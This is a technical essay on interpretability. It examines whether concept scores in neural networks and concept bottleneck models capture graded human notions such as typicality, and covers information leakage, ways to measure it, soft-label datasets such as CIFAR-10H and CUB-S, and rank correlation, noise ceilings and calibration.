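A weak activation could be a weaker case of the concept, a case of another concept, or noise, and it is often impossible to tell which from the activation value alone. Liu and Deng explain that a language model represents more features than it has independent directions, so the directions of different concepts have to overlap.

Suppose that a latent reads the direction (1, 0), with b = −0.2, and that "bird" has this same direction. "Aeroplane" has the direction (0.3, 0.95), which overlaps with it slightly. An input with "bird" at a strength of 0.6 gives an activation of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. An input with "aeroplane" at a strength of 2 gives 2 × 0.3 − 0.2, which is also 0.4. High activations are much less ambiguous, because "aeroplane" would need a strength of 10 to match "bird" at a strength of 3.

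This explains why researchers prefer top activations, but a threshold can also remove correct responses. Lowering b to −0.7 would remove both the false response to the aeroplane and the correct response to the faint bird. If atypical birds such as penguins tend to produce weak activations, a threshold removes the cases for which a graded score would be most useful.

The evidence on real latents is limited. The weak activations of the latent for Python comments look more like noise or other concepts than like weaker cases of the concept, but other latents may behave differently. Weak activations are unlikely to be noise alone, since reconstruction got worse when Quirke and colleagues reduced latent activations to 0 or 1.

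Explaining each band separately could help distinguish these possibilities. If neighbouring bands have the same explanation, the weaker one may contain weaker cases of the same concept. If their explanations differ, the neuron probably responds to several concepts. If a band's best explanation matches no better than it would with the activations shuffled among the images, the band is probably noise. Even if every band had the same explanation, this would show only that the activation varies within one concept. A photograph may activate a bird neuron weakly because the bird is a penguin, is small, or is hidden by fog, and these causes correspond to typicality, intensity and probability. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to vary one while holding the others constant, for example by comparing robins and penguins of the same size in equally clear photographs.

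## Graded scores in models that predict through concepts

The output of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) depends on its concept scores, so training can favour any scores that improve the output, whether or not they describe the concept better. By contrast, a score that an analyst reads out of a finished network has no effect on that network's output.

### From concept scores to an answer

A bottleneck model that names bird species works in four steps:

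1. The concept encoder, usually a large neural network, computes a raw score for each concept from the photograph.
2. The model may convert each raw score with the sigmoid function and may then round the result to 0 or 1.
3. The label predictor, often a single linear layer, multiplies each concept's value by a weight for each species and adds up the results.
4. The model gives the species with the highest total as its answer.

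Researchers call a person's correction of a concept value before step 3 an intervention.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways of training the two parts, all from the original work of Koh and colleagues. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the annotators' concept labels and never sees the encoder's scores. In sequential training, the encoder learns first and the label predictor then learns from its scores. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

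λ × (concept error) + (task error)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. Only joint training adjusts the encoder to suit the final answer. With λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network with a layer of units named after concepts.

### What the encoder passes on

| Type of bottleneck | Value passed on for "striped" | What a middle value can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | There are no middle values |
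| Soft | 0.7, or the raw score 0.85 | Probability, if the model has learned only the concept |
| Probabilistic | A bell curve with a centre and a width | The width expresses uncertainty about the photograph |
| Embedding | A list of numbers | Depends on the whole list |
| Similarity-based | Closeness to the phrase "striped" | Resemblance to whatever the phrase stands for in the model |
| Ordinal | Level 2 out of 3 | A grade that annotators have defined |

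In a concept embedding model (CEM), the bottleneck uses the photograph to compute two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's probability. If the lists are (4, 1) and (0, 3) and the probability is 0.7, the label predictor receives 0.7 × (4, 1) + 0.3 × (0, 3) = (2.8, 1.6). Both lists change from one photograph to the next, so the label predictor can receive very different numbers for two photographs that have the same 0.7 probability for "striped".

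A probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) represents each concept as a bell curve over possible embeddings. The curve's width separates uncertainty from the rest of the score, but the position of its centre still doesn't correspond to a fixed degree of the concept. The version that Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues tested in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) draws 50 samples for each prediction.

Similarity-based bottlenecks don't need human concept labels. Several use CLIP, which embeds images and texts in a shared space (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025, *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*). The score for "striped" is roughly the cosine between the embedding of the photograph and that of the phrase. Some designs feed the cosine directly to the label predictor, while the label-free CBM trains its own encoder to reproduce it. These scores are already graded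 and could follow typicality, since a photograph of a robin may be closer to "bird" than one of a penguin. They could just as well reflect the background or a caption in the picture. Debole and colleagues found that supervision from models like CLIP can differ noticeably from expert annotation, and that good final predictions were often based on poor concepts.

Ordinal bottlenecks start from graded labels. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REC-CBM*, built one for marking students' written answers, in which each concept is one dimension of the marking rubric. For each dimension, the encoder gives a probability to every level and then calculates the average level. If levels 0 to 3 have probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.1. Ordinary classification training ignores the order of the levels, so Zhao and colleagues add a penalty for every pair of answers to which annotators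 gave different levels:

−ln(1/(1 + e<sup>−d</sup>))

Here d is the score of the better answer minus the score of the worse one. The penalty is 0.31 if the better answer scores one level higher, 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 1.31 if the better answer scores one level lower.

The average still mixes degree with uncertainty. An answer that is certainly at level 2 and one that is equally likely to be at level 1 or level 3 both score 2. REC-CBM also corrects the scores before it computes the final mark, on the assumption that they contain annotators' errors. It pulls scores on noisier dimensions more strongly towards zero and adjusts scores on related dimensions in light of one another. For example, with invented weights, the corrected clarity score might be 0.8 times the original clarity score plus 0.1 times the evidence score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer with an original clarity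 score of 0.5 would then get a corrected score of 0.40 if its evidence score is 0 and 0.50 if its evidence score is 1. The corrected score may be a better estimate, but a teacher can no longer read it as a judgement of clarity alone.

### How 0.90 and 0.95 can encode a class

Suppose that a model has to tell apart two bird species, A and B, and that its only concept is "has a beak". Every bird of both species has a beak, so every training photograph has the label 1. The trained encoder nevertheless gives 0.90 to photographs of species A and 0.95 to photographs of species B. The label predictor calculates the probability of species B from the score s as

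P(B) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−200(s − 0.925)</sup>)

which is 0.007 for species A and 0.993 for species B. The model names every bird correctly. Its concept accuracy is also perfect, since both scores count as "present" at the usual threshold of 0.5. The explanation is nonetheless false, because the beak cannot distinguish the species. The gap of 0.05 is a code for the species, with the boundary at 0.925.

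Joint training favours such a code. The usual error for a score s on a photograph labelled 1 is −ln s, so scores of 0.90 and 0.95 give an average concept error of 0.078, whereas scores of 1 would give zero. But the code also reduces the task error from 0.693, the value for guessing between two species, to 0.007, so it lowers the total error as long as λ is below about 8.8. Raising λ further might only move the scores closer together. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 give an average concept error of 0.0055, and a label predictor with larger weights could still separate them.

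A model that passes on raw scores instead of probabilities can separate the species more widely with less concept error. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95 correspond to raw scores of 2.20 and 2.94 before the sigmoid, a gap of 0.75, while 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to 4.60 and 6.91, a gap of 2.31. Parisini and colleagues describe both probabilities and raw scores as over-expressive when the labels are binary, because they can carry information that the labels do not contain. In their experiments, leakage fell as λ increased but levelled off above zero, and training often failed when λ was much above 10.

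### Two kinds of leakage and how to measure them

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concept-task leakage, a concept score contains more information about the final label than the true concept does. In inter-concept leakage, two concept scores contain more information about each other than the true concepts do. Both definitions use entropy and mutual information. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. A label that is equally likely to be either of two species has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information, I, is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

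For concept i, let c<sub>i</sub> be the true value, ĉ<sub>i</sub> the model's score and y the final label. The concept-task leakage is

CTL<sub>i</sub> = max(0, I(ĉ<sub>i</sub>; y)/H(y) − I(c<sub>i</sub>; y)/H(y))

and the inter-concept leakage between concepts i and j is

ICL<sub>ij</sub> = max(0, I(ĉ<sub>i</sub>; ĉ<sub>j</sub>)/√(H(ĉ<sub>i</sub>)H(ĉ<sub>j</sub>)) − I(c<sub>i</sub>; c<sub>j</sub>)/√(H(c<sub>i</sub>)H(c<sub>j</sub>)))

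The model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts. In the beak example, the true concept is always 1 and so gives no information about the species, while the score is enough to determine the species exactly. With equal numbers of each species, the CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

The two kinds often occur together. In one experiment, Parisini and colleagues trained models on two binary concepts, with a label of 1 if at least one concept was present. When the first concept is absent, the label depends entirely on the second. In jointly trained soft models, the scores for the first concept split into groups according to the second concept and the label. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of these scores was closer to the label's than to the first concept's.

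Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a different quantity,

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

which is the information that all the scores together add about the label once all the true concepts are known. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had already defined leakage in this way. The measure can disagree with CTL. In the experiment with two concepts, the true concepts fully determine the label, so there is nothing left for the scores to add and this measure is zero. CTL is positive, because the score for the first concept knows something about the label that the first concept alone does not.

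Accuracy gives a simpler measure. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. For the two species with beaks, this is 100% minus 50%, or 50 percentage points. Debole and colleagues start with the concepts that correlate least with the label, which should predict it badly. They then add the other concepts one by one and record how much better the model's scores predict the label than the true concepts do.

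Interventions can also reveal leakage. If a label predictor relies on hidden codes, supplying the correct concept values removes those codes and can make its answers worse. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on computer-generated pictures of shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both had accuracies that rounded to 100% on the concepts and on the task. When the researchers supplied all the true concepts, the model with λ = 0.1 did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, but the accuracy of the model with λ = 0.01 was 67 percentage points lower. Across eight datasets, CTL had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with this drop in accuracy. A model that passes the intervention test may still leak.

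### Leakage by architecture

Skirzyński and colleagues compared four architectures on a benchmark of cartoon robots of two types. They generated the robots with a program, so they knew which body parts each robot had and how those parts determined its type. The models learned 12 concepts, such as a round head or a particular foot shape. The values below come from one training run of each architecture.

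| Architecture | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

A CTL of 0.1084 means that the average concept score contains extra information equal to about 11% of the uncertainty about the robot's type. The order of the first three is consistent with the idea that richer representations can leak more information, although one run is not enough to establish small differences.

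The energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM) scores how compatible an image, a set of concept values and a label are with one another, giving the best matches the lowest "energy". *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) credits this design with reducing leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues instead attribute the ECBM's near-zero leakage scores to the fact that, before any intervention, it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. The concept scores therefore do not need to carry extra information about the label, so a low leakage score does not show that the concepts explain the prediction.

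The first intervention makes the ECBM switch to predicting from its concepts. When the researchers defined the concepts exactly as in the rule behind the labels, correcting up to one concept per robot lowered the model's accuracy from 87.3% to 85.0%. Accuracy rose to 91.0% only when they corrected every concept.

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested the effect of replacing a score without correcting it. They rounded each selected score to the model's own answer, "present" or "absent", so a score of 0.7 became "present". Because no answer changed, any loss of accuracy had to come from losing the other information in the score or from a change in how the model predicts. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots that received an intervention.

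| Architecture | True labels in training: own answers | True labels in training: correct values | CLIP labels in training: own answers | CLIP labels in training: correct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0 | +27.7 | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Concept embedding model | −18.0 | +9.3 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | −17.7 | −6.7 | −13.8 | −9.7 |
| Energy-based CBM | −6.0 | +3.5 | −44.5 | −43.2 |

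With concept labels from CLIP, using the models' own answers hurt performance about as much as using the correct ones, and Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models rely on leakage. The standard CBM with true labels showed no drop in performance, although its CTL was above zero. The two results can differ because CTL measures what a score contains, while the test with the model's own answers measures what the label predictor uses.

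The same problem appeared with real birds, in CUB photographs of 25 species. A label-free CBM named 84.8% of the birds correctly, but only 44.5% after the researchers corrected every concept. The same correction raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on the original human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures also come from one run.

A robot in this benchmark either has antennae or lacks them, so rounding the scores could not remove degrees of the concept. It could remove information about uncertainty, as when a detector gives 0.55 because the knees are barely visible. Concepts such as "striped" and "bird" do come in degrees, which rounding would also remove, so a drop in accuracy could result from that loss as well as from removing leakage.

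### Binarising or constraining the score

The case against leakage is strongest when people act on the explanation. In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts describes. If the score for tumour grade also encodes information about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade erases that information, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

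A hard bottleneck prevents this by passing on only 0 or 1. In the beak example, both species get a 1, so the code disappears. Parisini and colleagues hold that independently trained hard models are unable to leak by construction, and they measured leakage close to zero on several datasets. Makonnen and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that hard concepts also leak, though less.

A hard score can contain extra information because the encoder makes errors. Suppose the encoder misses the beak in 10% of the photographs of species A, perhaps because those birds often face away from the camera, and in none of the photographs of species B. A score of 0 then occurs only for species A, and the CTL is about 0.05 even though the encoder was never trained on species labels. Independent training at least keeps the label predictor from learning to exploit such errors, because it is trained only on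 the true concept values.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that ordinary training checks only whether a score contains information about its concept, not whether it contains anything else. The paper's method keeps the score continuous but gives it a target that depends only on the concept label. For a binary concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. During training, the method penalises the score's squared distance from the target and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the score.

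In the beak example, both species have a target of 3, so training penalizes any gap between their scores. The noise also makes small gaps hard to detect. Raw scores of 2.20 and 2.94 are only about 0.75 apart, and with this much noise a predictor given a single noisy score would identify the right species about 65% of the time.

If the labels are binary, both remedies treat true degrees as leaked information. A hard bottleneck gives the robin and the penguin a 1 for "bird", and the constrained model pulls both towards 3. The hard bottleneck also exaggerates small differences at the boundary, since a score of 0.49 becomes 0 while 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. A developer could keep some of the order by defining several hard concepts, such as "at least slightly striped" and "at least clearly striped".

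The constrained model can preserve degrees if annotators supply them. For continuous concepts, Almudévar and colleagues set the target to 3 times the label, so typicality ratings of 0.9 for the robin and 0.6 for the penguin would give targets of 2.7 and 1.8. Binary labels, with targets of 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", can also preserve some information about degree if annotators disagree. If 60% of the labels for similar photographs say "present", the score that minimizes the squared penalty is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, which reflects the split.

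### The case for keeping the extra information

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) takes the opposing position. Annotators rarely label everything that matters, so Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a useful model needs some way to carry the missing information. For example, a model that uses only the listed concepts cannot classify reptiles well if "scales" is not among them, however accurately it recognises the others.

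He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. First, it must supply the information about the label that the listed concepts lack. Second, each concept's representation must be divisible into a part that an intervention changes and a remainder, so that the first part contributes what the true concept would. To encourage both, he adds a training term that measures the error in the final answer when all the concept values are replaced with their true values. The model then learns to use the concepts as a person would supply them and to keep the remaining information elsewhere.

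His main experiment used the CUB birds with only 22 concepts. A hybrid model had 22 units for these concepts and 500 more with no assigned meaning. With the extra training term, it named 73.3% of the birds correctly, against 47.6% for an independently trained model restricted to the concepts. The two models recognised the concepts almost equally well. The hybrid had a 93.7% chance of ranking a photograph that shows a concept above one that doesn't, and the restricted model had a 93.9% chance.

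Espinosa Zarlenga then compared each label predictor's five largest weights for a species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, nearly as many as two training runs of the restricted model (4.45). Without the extra term, the overlap was only 2.01. He concludes that common measures give no reason to call the leaky model less interpretable, and that claims that it is are unfalsifiable until someone defines interpretability. He accepts that leakage can make interventions useless in badly trained models and may fail when the data change.

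The robot images include such a change, since the training images contained only six of the ten foot shapes and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. The embeddings still contained information about whether an unfamiliar foot was pointy or flat. A classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could tell the two apart with at least 99% accuracy, but one trained on familiar feet reached only 30% to 90%, and the model's own label predictor made little use of the information. With every concept corrected, none of the bottleneck models beat an ordinary network, which reached 88%. Leakage can therefore make up for missing concepts on familiar cases but fail to do so on new ones.

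The weakness of this position for graded concepts is that a concept's score may not show degree. The definition of benign leakage compares the part that an intervention changes with the true concept, which in these experiments is a binary label. If typicality helps to identify a species, the difference between a robin and a penguin goes beyond the label "bird" and so belongs in the remainder. The model keeps the degree and may use it, but a person who reads the score for "bird" may not see it there. The two sides disagree about how much information a model should carry, but neither side's experiments test whether a score orders the members of a concept as people do. Such a test would give at least one definite meaning to the claim that leakage makes a score harder to interpret.

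### Telling a degree from leaked information

The averages 0.90 and 0.95 are not enough to identify leakage. If the concept is "bird" and the classes are seabirds and land birds, the same averages could reflect real differences in typicality. The following table uses invented values for four photographs, all labeled 1 for "bird".

| Photograph | Class | Typicality rating | Score that follows typicality | Score that encodes the class |
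|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | Seabird | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gull | Seabird | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Chicken | Land bird | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Robin | Land bird | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Both scores average 0.90 for seabirds and 0.95 for land birds, and they differ only within each class. The first score ranks the gull above the penguin and the robin above the chicken, as the ratings do, while the second gives every member of a class the same value. The first also predicts the class less well, since a boundary at 0.925 misclassifies the gull and the chicken.

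CTL with binary labels would count both scores as leaky. The label "bird" is 1 for all four photographs and gives no information about the class, so any information in the score counts as excess. A suitable test needs human ratings r and two quantities:

- I(ĉ; r | y, c), the information that the score gives about the ratings among items with the same class and the same concept label. It should be clearly above zero for a degree.
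- I(y; ĉ | r, c), the information that the score still gives about the class once the rating and the concept label are known. It should be close to zero if nothing has leaked.

A score can contain both a degree and a leaked code, and then both quantities are positive. Noise in the ratings can also make the second quantity positive, so researchers would have to estimate how much of it the noise explains. The majority-voted CUB labels cannot replace ratings, because they do not vary within a species. The ratings must also measure what the developer claims the score represents, such as typicality or intensity.

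Researchers could test where the order of the scores comes from, without using ratings, by training the same architecture on the same photographs and concept labels but with a different task, such as telling large birds from small ones. If the original scores encoded the difference between seabirds and land birds, that information would no longer help with the task, and the new scores should vary with size instead. If the robin still scored above the chicken and the gull above the penguin, the order probably did not come from the original task, though it could still reflect something other than typicality, such as how common each bird is in the training data.

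## Collecting graded human judgements and comparing scores with them

To test whether a concept score orders items as people do, researchers need graded human judgements. The wording of the question people are asked determines which quantity those judgements measure.

### Five ways of asking

| Method | Example | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality rating | "How good an example of a bird is a penguin, from 1 to 7?" | Typicality |
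| Share of "yes" answers | "Is a bat a bird?", put to many people | How widely people accept the item as a member |
| Repeated question | The same question a month later | How settled one person's answer is |
| Forced choice | "Which is the better example of a bird, a robin or a penguin?" | The order of two items |
| Weight spread over labels | "How likely is it that this picture shows a bird, a frog or an aeroplane?" | One person's uncertainty |

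Typicality ratings now cover many more categories than Rosch's ten. *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories* (Banks and Connell, 2022) includes 50 abstract categories, such as crimes and emotions. Sixty people named as many members of each category as they could in a minute, and a separate group then rated how good an example each of 2,234 members was.

Asking people the same question twice shows how much of the share of "yes" answers comes from people who are undecided. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, asked 60 students the same membership questions twice, about a month apart. For fish, sports and tools, the students changed 16% of their answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students had changed 12%, but the newer study used mostly borderline items. Only eight of its 132 items got the same answer from every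 student both times, and all eight were clear members, such as goldfish and hammers.

Forced choice avoids the problem that one person's 5 on a rating scale may be another's 6. It takes longer, since ten items make 45 pairs, and it doesn't measure how far apart two items are, even if everyone chooses the robin over the penguin.

A single vote also discards the voter's doubt. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, give the example of a picture that every annotator is 51% sure shows one thing and 49% sure shows another. All the votes go to the first label, so the picture looks completely clear. If each person m instead gives label k a weight p<sub>k</sub><sup>m</sup>, the soft label for M people is the average

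P(k) = (1/M) Σ<sub>m</sub> p<sub>k</sub><sup>m</sup>

which in this example is 0.51 for the first label and 0.49 for the second.

### CIFAR-10H: about fifty votes per picture

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 human labels for the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark. Each of 2,571 online workers sorted 200 pictures into ten categories, including bird, frog, aeroplane and ship. Each picture received 47 to 63 labels, with an average of 51, and its soft label is the share of those labels in each category.

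The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and the workers saw them enlarged. *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reports that 95% of labels matched the official category on average, but the match for single pictures ranged from 9% to 100%. Most of the disagreement was in about 30% of the pictures. The paper also fits cognitive models to the workers' answers.

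Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network from scratch, once with the official labels and once with the soft labels. On new CIFAR-10 pictures, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On pictures less similar to those in CIFAR-10, including zebras under "horse", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%.

The networks' probabilities changed more than their accuracy. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model's probabilities q fit a label p:

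−Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> ln q<sub>k</sub>

Suppose 80% of people call a picture a bird and 20% call it an aeroplane. A model that gives these labels probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has a cross-entropy of 0.93, while one that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has 0.50, the lowest possible value for that picture. Soft-label training reduced cross-entropy with the official labels from 0.7 to 0.5 on the CIFAR-10 pictures and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the less similar ones. The networks became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

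In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned eight networks already trained on 50,000 pictures. Average cross-entropy with the human answers on held-out pictures was 0.62 before fine-tuning. It fell to 0.53 after fine-tuning on official labels, to 0.39 with one average soft label per category, and to 0.31 with each picture's own soft label. About two thirds of the advantage of these individual soft labels over official labels came from information about which categories people generally confuse, such as cats and dogs. Only the remaining third came from differences between individual pictures, which a graded concept should capture.

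CIFAR-10H mainly measures whether people can tell what a blurry picture shows. Peterson and colleagues chose small pictures partly because people rarely disagree about sharp ones. Almost everyone would presumably label a sharp photograph of a penguin "bird", since none of the other nine labels fits, though penguins are atypical birds. The share of votes is therefore a poor measure of typicality.

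Asking each person for probabilities reduces the number of people needed per picture. Collins and colleagues asked 248 people for the most probable label of a CIFAR-10 picture, optionally the second most probable, a probability for each, and any labels that were definitely wrong. Their dataset, CIFAR-10S, covers 1,000 pictures, most of them among those with the greatest disagreement in CIFAR-10H. It used about six people per picture instead of 51, yet networks trained on it performed almost as well as those trained on CIFAR-10H. Their cross-entropy on held-out CIFAR-10H labels was 1.37, compared with 1.33 for training on CIFAR-10H and 2.03 for training on hard labels. However, each answer took considerably longer to give.

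### CUB-S: soft labels for the parts of birds

CIFAR-10H has graded labels for whole categories, but a bottleneck model needs labels for each concept. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, collected graded concept labels for photographs from the CUB test set to create CUB-S. Each of 89 people labelled two photographs on all 28 of CUB's concept groups, such as wing colour and beak shape, for a total of 4,984 soft labels. For each group, the labellers selected the attributes they considered plausible and dragged a bar for each one to a value between 0 and 100. About half the photographs were ones that bottleneck models usually got wrong, so the set is harder than CUB as a whole.

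The weights clustered at 0, 50 and 100. Collins and colleagues attribute the peaks at the two ends to people rounding to save effort. The middle peak is probably due to the bars starting at 50, so a weight of 50 may mean that someone was undecided or didn't move the bar.

Most people's weights added up to about 100 for each group, but a significant number of people regularly gave more. Eye colour totals stayed close to 100, while those for upper-body colour varied widely, partly because a bird can have several colours. Someone who gives a black-and-white wing 50 for black and 50 for white may mean that each colour covers half of it. The weights would then be intensities, although a bottleneck model will treat them as probabilities.

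### Correcting a model with an uncertain answer

Researchers normally assume that the person who intervenes on a model's concepts is certain and right. Collins and colleagues tested what happens when the person is uncertain or wrong, mostly with concept embedding models. They started with simulated uncertainty, using models that had to count the ones in rows of ten handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. At an uncertainty level of 0.4, a 1 received a random concept value between 0.6 and 1, and the researchers blended its image with a 0 in the same proportion. Models trained on certain labels gained much less from uncertain corrections than from certain ones, even at low levels of uncertainty. Training on uncertain labels restored part of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful. The experiment does not separate uncertainty from intensity, because a concept value of 0.7 is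 also the share of the 1 in the blended image.

The next experiments used the certainty marks from the original CUB annotations. The researchers had to convert marks such as "probably" into numbers, and their choice sometimes changed accuracy greatly. They also had to decide which attributes the doubt applied to. An annotator may hesitate between a dagger-shaped and a pointed beak but be sure that the beak isn't rounded. Treating the annotator as unsure about every shape could make the corrections much less useful.

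Corrections worked much better when they used labels averaged over a whole species than when they used one person's answer about one photograph. Like the majority vote used by Koh and colleagues, averaging removes individual mistakes but may also reveal the species.

Collins and colleagues used CUB-S only for testing. Models trained on concepts labelled as certain were less accurate when given its soft labels, and training on the coarser certainty marks recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Some of people's answers corrected a wrong species prediction, while others made a correct one wrong. The researchers also tested an idealised procedure that was given the species and the person's answers in advance and applied the most helpful remaining correction at each step. Accuracy rose quickly at first, then fell as the procedure had to use the less helpful answers. People's doubts may have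 been reasonable in these cases, but the models had not learned how to use them.

A model could instead take an answer and the uncertainty about it as separate inputs. In a simulation, *ReCBM* (2026) reversed some of a model's concept predictions, which produced confident errors and uncertain correct answers. It then corrected only the stated uncertainty and left the probabilities unchanged. Concept and task performance improved on all three datasets, including CUB. The paper did not test whether real people can supply such corrections.

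### Comparing two rankings

Spearman correlation is the usual measure when the order of the scores matters more than their units, as when people and a model each rank five birds from most to least typical.

| Bird | People's rank | Model's rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gull | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ostrich | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Penguin | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

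For n items without ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8

Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, and reversed rankings give −1. With only five birds, even 0.8 is weak evidence, because 8 of the 120 possible orders (one in 15) do at least that well. The spacing of the scores has no effect on ρ, so a model that scores the birds from 0.99 down to 0.95 gets the same result as one that scores them from 0.9 down to 0.1, provided both rank the birds in the same order.

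### The noise ceiling

Human ratings contain random error that no model can predict, which limits how strongly a model's scores can correlate with the average ratings. One way to estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, is to split the raters at random into two halves and correlate the halves' average ratings. If this correlation is r, the reliability of the average over all raters is about 2r/(1 + r), and the ceiling is the square root of that reliability.

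If the halves correlate at r = 0.6, the reliability is 0.75 and the ceiling is about 0.87. A model that correlates at 0.70 with the ratings therefore reaches about 81% of the ceiling. The formulas assume ordinary correlations, so they are only approximate for rank correlations. Rosch's halves correlated at 0.97 or more, which puts the ceiling above 0.99, so rater noise cannot explain why a model correlates at only 0.70 with such averages.

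### High overall, zero among the birds

A correlation over a mixed list can be high even if the model has no graded concept. In the following invented case, people ranked ten items by how good an example of a bird each one is.

| Item | People's rank | Model's score | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Gull | 2 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0.97 | 3 |
| Ostrich | 4 | 0.95 | 5 |
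| Penguin | 5 | 0.98 | 2 |
| Bat | 6 | 0.04 | 7 |
| Butterfly | 7 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Aeroplane | 8 | 0.03 | 8 |
| Dog | 9 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Chair | 10 | 0.02 | 9 |

Over all ten items, Σd² is 40 and ρ is 0.76. Within the five birds, and within the five other items, Σd² is 20 and ρ is exactly 0. The model separates the birds from the other items, but its order within each group is uncorrelated with people's order.

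A longer list does not solve the problem. If half the items are birds, a model that only separates birds from non-birds, as a yes-or-no label could, will score about 0.75 on average, however many items there are. To test for typicality, researchers therefore have to calculate the correlation among the category members alone. They also need a separate noise ceiling for the members, because items with similar ratings are harder to order reliably.

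### Calibration

For a score that claims to be a probability, the right order is not enough. A model is calibrated if the concept is present in about 70% of the items that it scores 0.7. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts items into groups with similar scores and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N) × |share with the concept in group b − average score in group b|

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of items in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model scores 100 photographs at 0.9 and another 100 at 0.2. If 70 of the first group and 20 of the second show a red bird, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

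A model can be well calibrated but rank badly, or the reverse. If half of all photographs show a bird, a model that gives every photograph a score of 0.5 has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 but cannot rank the photographs. A score that ranks birds perfectly by typicality can still be badly calibrated as a probability of membership, because every clear member, typical or not, should score close to 1.

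Collins and colleagues also measured the calibration of the people who labelled CUB-S, using the average of the original CUB labels for each species as an approximate truth. Most people were reasonably well calibrated, partly because some attributes were easy to rule out. For example, few birds are purple, and nearly everyone gave purple a zero. On average, people set low probabilities too low and high ones too high. Some of these apparent errors may be correct for the individual photograph, whose details a species average leaves out.

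### Word frequency, familiarity and image quality

Typical items also tend to be familiar and have common names. *Penguins don't fly*, a study of picture naming in people with aphasia, a language disorder, found that typicality ratings correlated with familiarity at about 0.37 in absolute value, with word frequency at 0.27 and with the age at which people learn a word at 0.18. A language model could therefore score "robin" as a more typical bird than "cassowary" only because "robin" appeared more often in its training text.

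Researchers can choose typical and atypical items with equally common names, or remove the effect of frequency statistically. If the model's score correlates at r<sub>mt</sub> with typicality and r<sub>mf</sub> with frequency, and typicality and frequency correlate at r<sub>tf</sub>, the partial correlation is

(r<sub>mt</sub> − r<sub>mf</sub>r<sub>tf</sub>)/√((1 − r<sub>mf</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>tf</sub>²))

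With r<sub>mt</sub> = 0.5, r<sub>mf</sub> = 0.8 and r<sub>tf</sub> = 0.4, the partial correlation is only 0.33. Controlling for frequency can remove too much of the correlation, because frequent encounters with robins may be part of the reason people consider them typical.

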